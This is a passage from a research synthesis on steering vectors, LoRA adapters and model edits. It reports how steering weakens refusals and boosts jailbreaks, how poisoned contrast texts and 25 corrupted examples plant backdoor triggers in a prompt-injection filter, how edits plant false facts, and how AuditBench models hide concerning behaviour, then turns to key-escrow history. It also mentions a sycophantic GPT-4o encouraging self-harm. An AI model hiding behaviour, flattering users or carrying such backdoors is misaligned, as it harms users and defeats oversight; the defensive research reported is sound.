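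A group could choose together, as a school board might for its schools, but then the minority has to live with the majority's values. If the developer chooses, users depend on the developer again, which user control was supposed to end. Even private choices can be troubling. Some people would pick a model that always agrees with them, and the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users also encouraged self-harm.

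The people affected by a setting probably have the best claim to choose it, or at least to know about it. That principle would require the shop to tell its customers about the discounts. It doesn't settle what changes a parent may make to how a teenager's homework tutor handles religion or politics.

Steering can also bring in values that nobody chose. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three small open models and measured the side effects on 17 sets of test questions. Steering barely changed scores on reasoning tests, but it often changed social behavior, such as flattery, and moral and political judgments. Steering models to stop contradicting the documents they were given moved Gemma-2-2B to the political left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. Llama also became more openly biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even with a version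 of the method designed to limit side effects.

### Well-meant changes that weaken safety

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes that an ordinary business might want. One vector made models more compliant, so that they would stop refusing harmless requests. The researchers built it from 100 harmless instructions, each with a refusal and a helpful reply. The other vector made models answer in JSON, a format other software can read. They built that one from 400 requests, with and without an instruction to use JSON. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, all fairly old models.

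Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of Llama-2's replies in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. But the models also answered more of a set of 400 harmful requests. Llama-3 went from answering 2% of them to 38.5% with the compliance vector, and Llama-2 went from 0% to 11.5% with the JSON vector.

Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that tries combinations of persuasive tactics succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks showed smaller increases, but the researchers tested these on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two extra answers.

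Unsurprisingly, a vector against refusing also reduces refusals of harmful requests. The JSON result is more worrying, because a file format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the cause is in the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually starts with words like "Sorry, I can't", and the rest follows from that opening. A JSON reply starts with a bracket instead. When the researchers compared the models' word predictions with and without steering, the biggest differences were in the first few tokens.

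The attackers in these tests could only send messages and had no access to the vector. Accidental safety loss is therefore mainly a problem for deployers, whose customers may include people looking for a weakness. Someone who steers a private model a little too far toward compliance does no harm unless somebody asks it for something harmful.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering can make a model more or less safe. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on traits including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They combined steering with two simple jailbreaks, one that forbids the model to apologize or refuse and one that makes it begin with a set sentence. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the jailbreaks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.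 When they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, the change was typically less than 15 points. The larger Qwen models changed more than the smaller ones, even though they were harder to attack before steering.

A steering vector's effect is hard to predict from its name. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to attack, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems or toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack. The LGBTQ rights vector also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

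### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues trace much of this to the *refusal direction*, which is in effect a steering vector made by contrasting harmful instructions with harmless ones. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse more. A steering vector for another trait may happen to point partly in the opposite direction, in which case adding that vector makes the model refuse less.

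The formality vector from the two-number example was (2, −1). Suppose the refusal direction in that model is (0, 1). Adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 changes activations of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), which makes the model more formal but halves its push toward refusing. Removing the vector's component along the refusal direction leaves (2, 0), which adds formality without affecting refusal.

In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the differences in how much each vector helped or hindered the jailbreak that sets the opening sentence, but it explained almost none in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

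However, removing a vector's overlap with the standard refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Refusal probably depends on several directions, and later layers may recreate what the researchers removed. The standard refusal direction is therefore useful for identifying risky vectors but not for fixing them.

### Broader misalignment

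Some vectors do much wider damage, though these came from deliberately bad training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, averaged the difference in activations, and added that average to the original model as a steering vector.

The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested, including disinformation and financial advice, which have nothing to do with code. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice also led to harmful answers outside those subjects. Stronger steering increased the harm until the text began to become incoherent.

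A formality vector made from ordinary texts is unlikely to do anything like this. The result matters more to people who load a vector somebody else made, since a vector made from a narrow task can affect the model's behavior on every subject, and its maker may have corrupted the file on purpose.

### Removing the unsafe part of a vector

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci showed in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that users can avoid most of this safety loss. Their method, CAST, starts from a random direction and searches for one that is better to remove than the standard refusal direction.

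At each step, the software removes the current direction from the steering vector and checks the steered model on three sets of prompts:

- On harmful prompts, the model should be at least as likely to refuse as it was without steering.
- On prompts about the chosen trait, it should behave much as it did with the original vector.
- On harmless prompts that look suspicious, it should not refuse more than it did without steering.

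The software then adjusts the direction to improve the first result. If the second or third gets worse than a set limit, the software gives that requirement more weight in the next step. Finally, it stretches the cleaned vector back to its original length, so (2, 0) in the small example would become about (2.24, 0).

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and *corrigibility*, a model's willingness to accept correction. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven scenarios (six with a jailbreak and one without).

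| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Cleaned with CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

With the cleaned vectors, the two Qwen models were harder to attack than with no steering. The vectors' average effect was still 88% to 113% of the original, depending on the model. The improvement held for three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had left out of the search. Llama's refusal rate for borderline but harmless requests was up to about 4 percentage points higher than with the original vectors, and refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed.

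This is strong evidence that the safety loss is mostly avoidable, at least for these traits and for models with up to 14 billion weights. A compliance vector may be harder to clean, because its whole purpose is to reduce refusals. The method protects only against harmful answers and excessive refusals, so it might not stop a model's political views from drifting.

To apply it, users must have the model's weights, because the search has to calculate how each change to the vector affects the output. The search also requires about 3,700 prompts, half of them harmful, and 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end chip, and users have to repeat it for each vector. As a shortcut, Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had found for the three traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector. The vector still raised the success rate of attacks by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 before the change.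 A search for that vector alone brought the success rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered model's.

A company with a competent engineer can manage all this. Someone who downloads a vector to try on a laptop probably won't, and a customer of a closed model can't, although the provider could do it for them. Xiong and colleagues also advise developers to attack their steered model before releasing it, and to repeat the tests whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes. The advice also suits deployers who steer a model for their customers.

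None of this stops a user who wants to remove the safeguards. They can skip the cleaning or deliberately make a vector that opposes refusal.

### Tested settings within fixed limits

A developer could clean and test the vectors once for everybody. It would pick a few traits, prepare a vector for each, and let users adjust the strength within the range it had tested. A user might get sliders for formality, length, technical detail and bluntness.

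The testing would be a lot of work. Four sliders with five positions each have 625 combinations. Trying 100 harmful requests on each one, in seven scenarios like Li and Kasneci's, would mean generating and judging 437,500 replies. Testing each slider separately would be far less work but also less reliable because, as Miehling and colleagues point out, researchers don't understand well how several changes interact. Raj found that settings that pass one set of tests can fail on new questions, so the limits would also need a safety margin.

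This would be a good trade for someone who only wants shorter or more formal answers. They would benefit from tests they could not run themselves, and could return a slider to zero if they disliked the result.

Other users would lose most of the benefits of custody. The developer can enforce the limits only on a model that it or a trusted host runs, so private requests would still go to an outside server. Users couldn't copy the vectors, and they could lose access to them if the service closed, as Goodfire's customers lost their feature controls. Researchers could study only the traits the developer made adjustable. The developer might offer a slider for bluntness but none for how favorably the model describes the developer's own products.

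With an open model, the developer could instead publish the cleaned vectors and recommend a range for each. Users would keep their privacy and could use the vectors for as long as they liked. Some people would ignore the recommended range, but they could already make a stronger vector themselves.

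## Tampering with shared vectors, adapters and edits

People who download a vector, an adapter or an edited model rely on everyone who handled it before them. Some tampering is easy to catch, but the cases below are harder because the file works as described and also does something else.

### Where someone can alter a file

A steering vector can, for example, make a model answer in Spanish. Its maker collects pairs of texts, computes the vector and uploads it to a repository such as Hugging Face. A user downloads it, and a program adds it to the model's activations.

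Anyone who can change the texts used to make a vector, or the examples used to train an adapter, can tamper with the result before the file exists. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a half-trained model.

Someone can also replace the finished file or impersonate its maker. Several Hugging Face accounts offer versions of Meta's Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta. Maruseac says security researchers run some of the others to show that people can't rely on a familiar name to tell who published a model. An attacker who takes over the real account can publish under Meta's own name.

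Finally, an attacker could tamper with the loading software, which sets the layer and strength at which it applies a vector. The altered software could apply an unaltered vector far too strongly or add a second one. Some programs also download a model in the background the first time a script loads it, so the user may never look at the file.

Repositories do little to stop this tampering. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), adapters spread without institutional review, and an attacker can merge one harmful adapter into many of other people's useful ones.

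### Corrupted steering vectors

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* tests corruption of the texts used to make steering vectors. The tests covered two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four harmless traits: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lowercase and using bold type. Each vector was made from 20 pairs of texts. A search program replaced about 6% of the words it was allowed to change, mostly with near-synonyms such as "concise" for "short", and kept the replacements that made the vector work against refusal.

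In the two-number model, a clean Spanish vector might be (2, 0), at right angles to the refusal direction (0, 1). Corrupted texts could turn it into (2, −1), which adds as much Spanish but pushes the model away from refusing. The cosine of the angle between this vector and the direction that suppresses refusal is 0.45, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. In the real models, the cosine was at most 0.10 for the clean vectors and between 0.22 and 0.59 for the corrupted ones.

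With the corrupted vectors, the models answered between 20% and 55% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the trait. With clean vectors at the same strength, they answered less than 11% in seven of the eight cases. On harmless prompts, the corrupted vectors were about as effective as the clean ones for their advertised purpose, and noticeably more effective in two cases.

The study assumes a careful user who recomputes the vector from the published texts, reads the texts and tries the vector on ordinary questions. These checks are unlikely to reveal the tampering. Recomputing the vector only confirms that it came from the published texts, which the attacker changed. Reading the texts helps little, even for a capable model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control set, but only 17 of 960 corrupted texts. Eleven of those 17 were versions of a single prompt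 about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the program had replaced "refrigerator" with something unsuitable for a child.

Removing the refusal direction from the corrupted vectors worked much better, closing on average 82% of the gap in harmful answers between corrupted and clean vectors. The same operation helped far less on the ordinary vectors Li and colleagues tested, probably because this attack targeted that one direction, while accidental damage to refusal involves several. The defense might therefore work less well against an attacker who targeted a different direction. The study of this attack didn't test vectors with other hidden purposes, such as making a model favor one company's products.

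The simplest defense is not to download a vector at all, since anyone with the model's weights can easily make one.

### Adapters with hidden triggers

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) built backdoors into adapters for a security filter. The filter was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with an adapter that made it label messages as harmless or as *prompt injections*, which are attempts to override another model's instructions.

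The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added copies of some of the attacks, each with a short phrase in front citing one internet standards document, and labeled these copies harmless.

| Corrupted examples added | Accuracy on the normal test | Attacks missed when they began with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

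Ten corrupted examples had no effect, but 25 gave the attacker complete control while accuracy on the normal test hardly changed. For a larger version of the model, with 7 billion weights, about 15 were enough.

The trigger was also broader than the phrase in the training data. In the adapter with 50 corrupted examples, citations of other documents in the same series triggered the behavior 96% of the time, while citations of other organizations' standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time. A tester who suspected that a citation was the trigger but tried the wrong series might conclude that the adapter was only slightly unreliable. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same phrase produced a different trigger, and the adapter responded to almost anything that began with the word "per".

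### Malicious edits

Some of the researchers who worked on reversing edits had already warned that edits could be misused. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that knowledge edits suit attackers because they need little compute or skill and leave most of the model unchanged. They imagine someone publishing a model that really is better at summarizing news but also contains a few planted political claims. The repository doesn't check whether the model was changed in any way beyond the training its publisher describes.

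An edit can have effects well beyond its subject. In earlier experiments that Youssef and colleagues review, inserting one sexist sentence into Llama 3 increased most other kinds of bias too. Inserting one unethical answer into a model made it more likely to give unethical answers on other topics.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well editing plants false facts in a model and what else it changes. Editing Llama3-8B with ROME, the rank-one editing method, raised the share of questions on which the model gave the planted answer from 22% to 99%. The table shows its scores on four general tests before and after edits that planted misinformation.

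| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| General knowledge | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| Math word problems | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Drawing inferences from a text | 85.2 | 83.9 |

Nobody would suspect tampering from these scores. But on more specific questions that the edits should not have affected, Llama3-8B kept its earlier answer only 42% of the time. Someone with a copy of the original model could look for such changes, but they would have to ask about the right subjects.

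The planted facts also didn't carry over well into multi-step reasoning. In a separate test, Llama3-8B repeated the planted facts every time, but only 21% of its answers to multi-step questions followed from them, compared with 16% before the edits. Such contradictions may help an investigator spot edits. Mao and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect edits directly, but these needed training for each editing method and did poorly on methods they hadn't been trained on.

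### What a signature proves

An ordinary capability test contains no trigger phrases, few harmful requests and almost certainly no question about the one fact someone has changed. Signatures instead provide assurance about where a file came from.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how model signing works. For every file, a program computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It lists the hashes and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

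A valid signature shows who issued the files and that nobody has changed them since. Impostors can sign their own files, so a signature exposes them only if the user checks the signer's name. It doesn't protect against corrupted data, or against software that misuses the files after the signature check.

Suppose a security firm trains Lelle's adapter without knowing that someone has added the 25 corrupted examples to its data. The firm signs the adapter and publishes it. A developer downloads it and finds the signature valid, because the firm issued the file and nobody has changed it. The developer then runs the 116 normal test messages. The adapter labels 111 of them correctly, as many as the clean one, and catches 55 of the 60 attacks. But it misses all 60 when they begin with the trigger phrase.

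The developer can still use the signature to identify whom to hold responsible. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), leaves users to decide which signers to trust. If a signer's claim turns out to be false, users can trust that signer less.

Signing can also expose a dishonest employee. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a method that gives the signer a certificate tied to their identity and lasting only long enough to sign one model. A log records every signature, so a company that monitors the log can notice if an insider signs something in its name.

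### Records of what went into a file

A *provenance record* lists what went into making a file, such as the base model, the dataset and the training steps. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the digital content standards group C2PA, suggests including a signed hash of the dataset to show whether anyone has changed it.

This would have helped the security firm only if the corruption happened after the firm recorded the hash. If the firm recorded the hash of its 546 clean examples and someone added 25 more before training, the hash of the training data would no longer match. But if the corrupted examples were already in the data when the firm recorded the hash, it would still match, and the firm would not detect the corruption.

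Uploaders could also falsify the training record, since repositories rarely check it. Youssef and colleagues want repositories to verify these records. Checking a steering vector takes little compute, because anyone with the texts used to make it can recompute it. Checking an adapter could require repeating the whole training run, and small differences in software or hardware could still produce a different file.

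Provenance records may be most useful after someone discovers a problem. OpenSSF wants to combine them in a tool that can list every model trained on a particular dataset. The firm's customers could then find out which other adapters were trained on the corrupted examples.

### The state of model signing

OpenSSF released the first full version of its signing software in April 2025, followed by the format specification in June and version 1.1 around October. In July 2026, Maruseac said version 1.2 would come out soon. Version 2 depends on a new format that can hold several signed claims, such as a test score and the name of the base model, in one file.

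The existing format covers adapters and vectors because it works with any type of file and treats a model as a collection of files in a folder. Someone could sign a steering vector together with its contrast texts and a file that gives the recommended layer and strength. But merging an adapter into a model produces new weights that the adapter's signature doesn't cover, so whoever merged it would have to sign the new files.

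Large publishers have begun to adopt model signing. The chipmaker NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models automatically as people upload them. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls signing an experimental feature in *Signature verification*.

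None of this helps a user who doesn't check signatures. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and other common software for running models will eventually verify signatures before loading a file, but he describes this as a possibility. For now, a hobbyist who downloads an adapter has to know that signatures exist and run the check separately.

### Looking for hidden behavior

Lelle tested a method for finding backdoors on 30 corrupted adapters and four clean ones. The method puts 21 short phrases, chosen as likely triggers, in front of known attacks and measures how many attacks get past the filter. It caught all 30 corrupted adapters when the list included citations from the right series, even without the exact trigger phrase. Without any such citations, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the measure, and the backdoors it missed worked only part of the time. It raised no false alarms, but four clean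 adapters are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

Scanning the file is faster because it doesn't require running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics from each adapter's changes to the attention part of one layer. They trained a scanner on 500 adapters for each of three model families, and it then correctly sorted all 50 harmless and 50 corrupted adapters in each family.

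This result is impressive, but a public repository would be a much harder test. The scanner raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%, which would mean wrongly flagging 6,000 of every 100,000 harmless adapters. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the scanner. Lelle's backdoors depended mainly on the feed-forward part of the layers, and this scanner would have nothing to measure in an adapter that changed only that part. Lelle's own file scan was perfect on the 1.5-billion-weight model but little better than guessing on the 7-billion-weight one.

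Other researchers have tried to make a model describe its own hidden behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known quirks, then trained a single adapter that made them report those quirks. They tested the adapter on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models made for such tests. Each model has a concerning behavior, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't admit when asked.

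An AI investigator that used the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, so an auditor who had to act on the first guess would do worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that behaviors were much harder to find when models had learned them from examples rather than from documents describing them.

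Two later methods are promising but have had less testing. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, detected all seven of the behaviors they planted, but their method needs the training data, which someone who downloads a stranger's adapter often won't have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples, which brought out hidden behavior without the trigger in controlled tests. The method still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

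### Suppressing a backdoor

Someone who suspects an adapter but can't find the trigger could try to weaken the adapter's effect. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with steering vectors. It finds the refusal direction in the original model and in the model with the adapter, then adds vectors in the last eight layers to restore the original tendency to refuse.

They tested five kinds of backdoor, all meant to make a model answer harmful requests, on three models. The patch cut the backdoors' average success rate from 74% to 78%, depending on the model, down to between 39% and 50%. Three older defenses made almost no difference. The patch took less than 20 seconds to make and lowered scores on math problems by about 2 points.

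An adapter is not safe to use if the model still answers four in ten harmful requests with it loaded, so the patch is more useful as an extra precaution than as a reason to load a suspect file. The patch probably wouldn't help with Lelle's security filter either, because that adapter labels messages and its backdoor doesn't depend on refusal.

### Exposure by holder

A developer that keeps its keys on its own servers has relatively few files to check and staff who can check them. It is also a far more valuable target, since one altered vector could affect every customer at once. Youssef and colleagues rate model developers as hard to attack except from the inside, but they rate the potential impact of an attack as high. Customers can't inspect the file, so the developer has to notice the change.

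When thousands of users hold their own files, an attacker usually reaches fewer people by tampering with one. But most of those files get little checking, and nobody can recall the bad copies. Youssef and colleagues consider people who run downloaded models moderately vulnerable, and people who only see the output more vulnerable. A newspaper's readers can't tell that a reporter's model contains a planted fact, and may not know that the reporter used a model.

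A company that puts a stranger's unchecked adapter into its product exposes itself and all its customers to the risk that the file is harmful. It can reduce this risk by starting from weights that the developer has signed and making its own vectors and edits, which takes little compute. It should also keep any downloaded adapter separate from the model, so that it can delete the adapter if something goes wrong.

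A clinic can't make its own version of an adapter trained on a hospital's patient records, and privacy rules may prevent it from inspecting the records. It would have to rely on the hospital's signature and whatever its own tests can find.

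## What happened with cryptographic key escrow, and what carries over to models

In *key escrow*, a third party keeps a copy of the cryptographic key that protects someone's messages and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The US government promoted a national key escrow system in 1993 and had given up on it by 2000. Some of the reasons it failed could also apply if an outside body held the keys to AI models, but others apply only to private messages.

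### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government persuaded AT&T, then his employer, to adopt the new design by agreeing to buy many of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

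The new version contained the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. The chips encrypted each call with an 80-bit cryptographic key, the *session key*. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged *law enforcement access fields*, strings of 128 bits with three parts:

- the chip's 32-bit serial number
- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with a *unit key* that belonged to that chip alone
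- a 16-bit *checksum*, a short number calculated from the session key and other details of the session, which the receiving chip used to check the field

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a *family key* that was the same in every device.

Two government agencies each held one share of every unit key. To listen to a call, investigators had to take three steps:

1. They recorded the call and its access field, and decrypted the field with the family key to find the serial number.
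2. They sent the serial number to both agencies, and each returned its share of the unit key.
3. They combined the shares, used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

The unit key was the exclusive-or of the two shares, which means each of its bits is 1 where the shares differ and 0 where they match. For example, the shares 1011 and 0110 produce the unit key 1101. If the shares are random, someone who holds only one learns nothing about the unit key, because the other share could make it any value. A corrupt official at one agency therefore couldn't decrypt anything without help from the other.

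Splitting the unit key protected it only until investigators reassembled it. They could then use it to decrypt any other call from that chip, and the mathematics did not limit them to the calls a court had approved.

### The flaw in the access field

Escrow worked only if callers sent genuine access fields, so a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a field that passed its check. In 1994, Blaze tested this check on a card the NSA had given him, which contained a later version of the chip. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could verify the field's checksum but not whether the encrypted session key was the right one.

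A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string passes about once in 65,536 tries. A caller could use their own chip to test random strings until one passed, a search Blaze calls "a very low barrier even in 1993". The other party's chip would accept this string and the call would go ahead with full encryption, but investigators who decrypted the field would find nothing useful in it.

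A longer checksum would have fixed the problem. With 64 bits, the same search would have taken about 18 quintillion tries. The access field would have needed more room, though, because the serial number and session key already took up 112 of its 128 bits.

The flaw let callers evade the escrow but didn't help anyone listen to other people's calls. After the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, the government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the technology still met its basic aim of giving people secure communications that police could tap with legal authority. NIST also stressed that the system was voluntary, which was reassuring about privacy but meant that a criminal who had heard of Clipper could buy a different product.

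### Why escrow failed in the market and in politics

Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum. Clipper required a special chip, while ordinary software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on Clipper.

Buyers also had to trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret and a government database of unit keys that foreign spies would want. They got little in return for these risks, since the access field was there for the police.

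The government's main leverage was export law, which treated encryption as a weapon. A company needed a license to sell strong encryption abroad, and products with escrow could get one. Officials later tried the same incentive with schemes called "key recovery". The pressure eased in 2000, when the United States relaxed its export rules. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) attributes the change to industry lobbying, looser rules in the European Union, court decisions against the US controls and the growing importance of online business.

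Police did not lose the ability to understand what they intercepted, though some officials had feared they would. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. In 2010, according to Blaze, investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it didn't stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six cases. They could often find the unencrypted text on a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures come from before encrypted messaging and locked smartphones became common, so they are weak evidence about how much encryption hinders the police today.

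### The arguments against escrow

Blaze and ten other specialists set out the general case against escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which they revised in 1998. All eleven wrote the 2015 report with four new co-authors, after the FBI's director and the British prime minister had again called for access to encrypted messages. The two reports rest on four main arguments.

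**Escrow destroys forward secrecy.** Many systems create a new cryptographic key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. This is called *forward secrecy*. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of reading old messages, which a thief can then steal. According to the 2015 report, many modern systems also use the same temporary cryptographic key to hide a message and to prove who sent it. Anyone who obtained that key from an escrow agent could therefore forge messages as well as read them.

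**Key escrow adds complexity.** In the late 1990s there were more than 800 encryption products worldwide and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States. US rules required escrow agents to answer official requests within two hours, day or night, which left little time to check that the officer and the court order were genuine. Small mistakes in encryption software can do enormous damage. The 2015 report gives the example of Heartbleed, a single missing check in a popular encryption program that went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft.

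An escrow agent holds many people's cryptographic keys in one place, so one theft or one bribed employee could expose them all. Splitting each key between two agents at least doubles the agents' costs, according to the earlier report, and investigators still have to assemble the parts somewhere.

**Governments have conflicting claims.** If the United Kingdom can demand access to an American company's messages, China can too. German and French organizations may not want a product that the US government can read. Abelson and colleagues thought in 2015 that this might be the greatest obstacle, because resolving it would take international agreements that many countries had no interest in signing.

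Two earlier scandals support the third argument. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through a feature of Vodafone Greece's equipment meant for lawful wiretaps. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists. Both companies had an official way to listen to customers that the wrong people used, though neither company held escrowed cryptographic keys.

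### The case for access

Supporters of access to encrypted data point out that a court can authorize a search of almost anything else. After a tribunal ruling against it in November 2026, the British government said that a judge can approve access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and added, "The online world is no different." On this view, a company shouldn't be able to design a product that puts evidence of child abuse or terrorism out of every court's reach.

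As FBI director, James Comey wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules. He argued that companies could build one more safely at the design stage than in a hurry when the police arrived with a warrant. Technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about such a scheme. If they were right, the fact that Clipper was voluntary was less of a weakness than it seems.

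The critics accepted lawful surveillance but objected that nobody knew how to build a front door that only honest people could use. They asked officials to propose a specific design that outsiders could test. The comparison with searching a house also understates the risk, because a forged warrant opens only one door, whereas a stolen escrow database could open millions.

The two reports assess the risks of access much better than its benefits. In 1998, Abelson and colleagues said they had not considered whether escrow would help the police. A reader could accept everything they say about risk and still think the risk is worth taking for the most serious crimes.

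They also did not object to every kind of escrow. A business that keeps spare cryptographic keys for its own files can lock them in a safe deposit box. It knows the staff who ask for them and can audit every use openly. The government's plans were so dangerous because they required fast and secret access on a huge scale.

### More recent failures

In May and June 2023, hackers who probably worked for the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They had obtained a *signing key*, a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to confirm the identity of people logging in. With it, they could make their own login passes.

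The Cyber Safety Review Board's official *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the intrusion to a series of avoidable mistakes. Microsoft created the signing key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open government and business accounts as well. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

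The State Department discovered the theft, which Microsoft had not noticed, because the department had paid for a premium service with a log of who opened its mailboxes. Microsoft then examined 46 possible explanations, but it still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the signing key when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024.

This case counts against developer custody at least as much as against escrow. Microsoft held its own signing key, and it had more money and expertise than most escrow agents ever will.

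The evidence from US telephone companies is less clear. In 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of them. The hackers stole call records, listened to some people in government and politics, and copied information about wiretaps and other court-ordered requests. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers may have been trying to reach systems for monitoring suspected foreign agents, but that officials thought their aims were broader. Nobody had yet established the full number of victims. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and agencies from other countries warned of related break-ins around the world.

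The case shows that records of lawful access are worth stealing, since a foreign government can learn from them which of its agents the police are watching. A body that released virology modules would have similar records, with the names of the laboratories that had requested modules and perhaps their reasons. The case doesn't prove that lawful access caused the breach, because the FBI and CISA did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems.

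### The British demand to Apple

The argument over access continues in the United Kingdom, where the government can issue a *technical capability notice*, a secret order requiring a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. It issued one to Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that stores the cryptographic keys for most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices. Apple can't read that data even under a court order.

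Apple withdrew the setting from the United Kingdom in February 2025, and says it has never built a master key to any of its products. A court filing described the order as covering iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American politicians objected, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. The government reportedly withdrew that order and issued a second, which people who follow the case believe applies only to the United Kingdom (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). In August 2026, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) announced that Apple had brought a second legal challenge.

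For almost two years, ministers refused to say whether the government had given Apple a secret encryption notice. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases, confirmed that it had. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal will consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. British customers still can't turn the setting on.

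The British government pressured the company that designed the product, and customers lost a protection without any official explanation. The government did not need to hold a cryptographic key itself. A similar law for AI could let a government order a developer to add a steering vector to a hosted model and forbid the developer from telling anyone.

### Lessons that carry over to models

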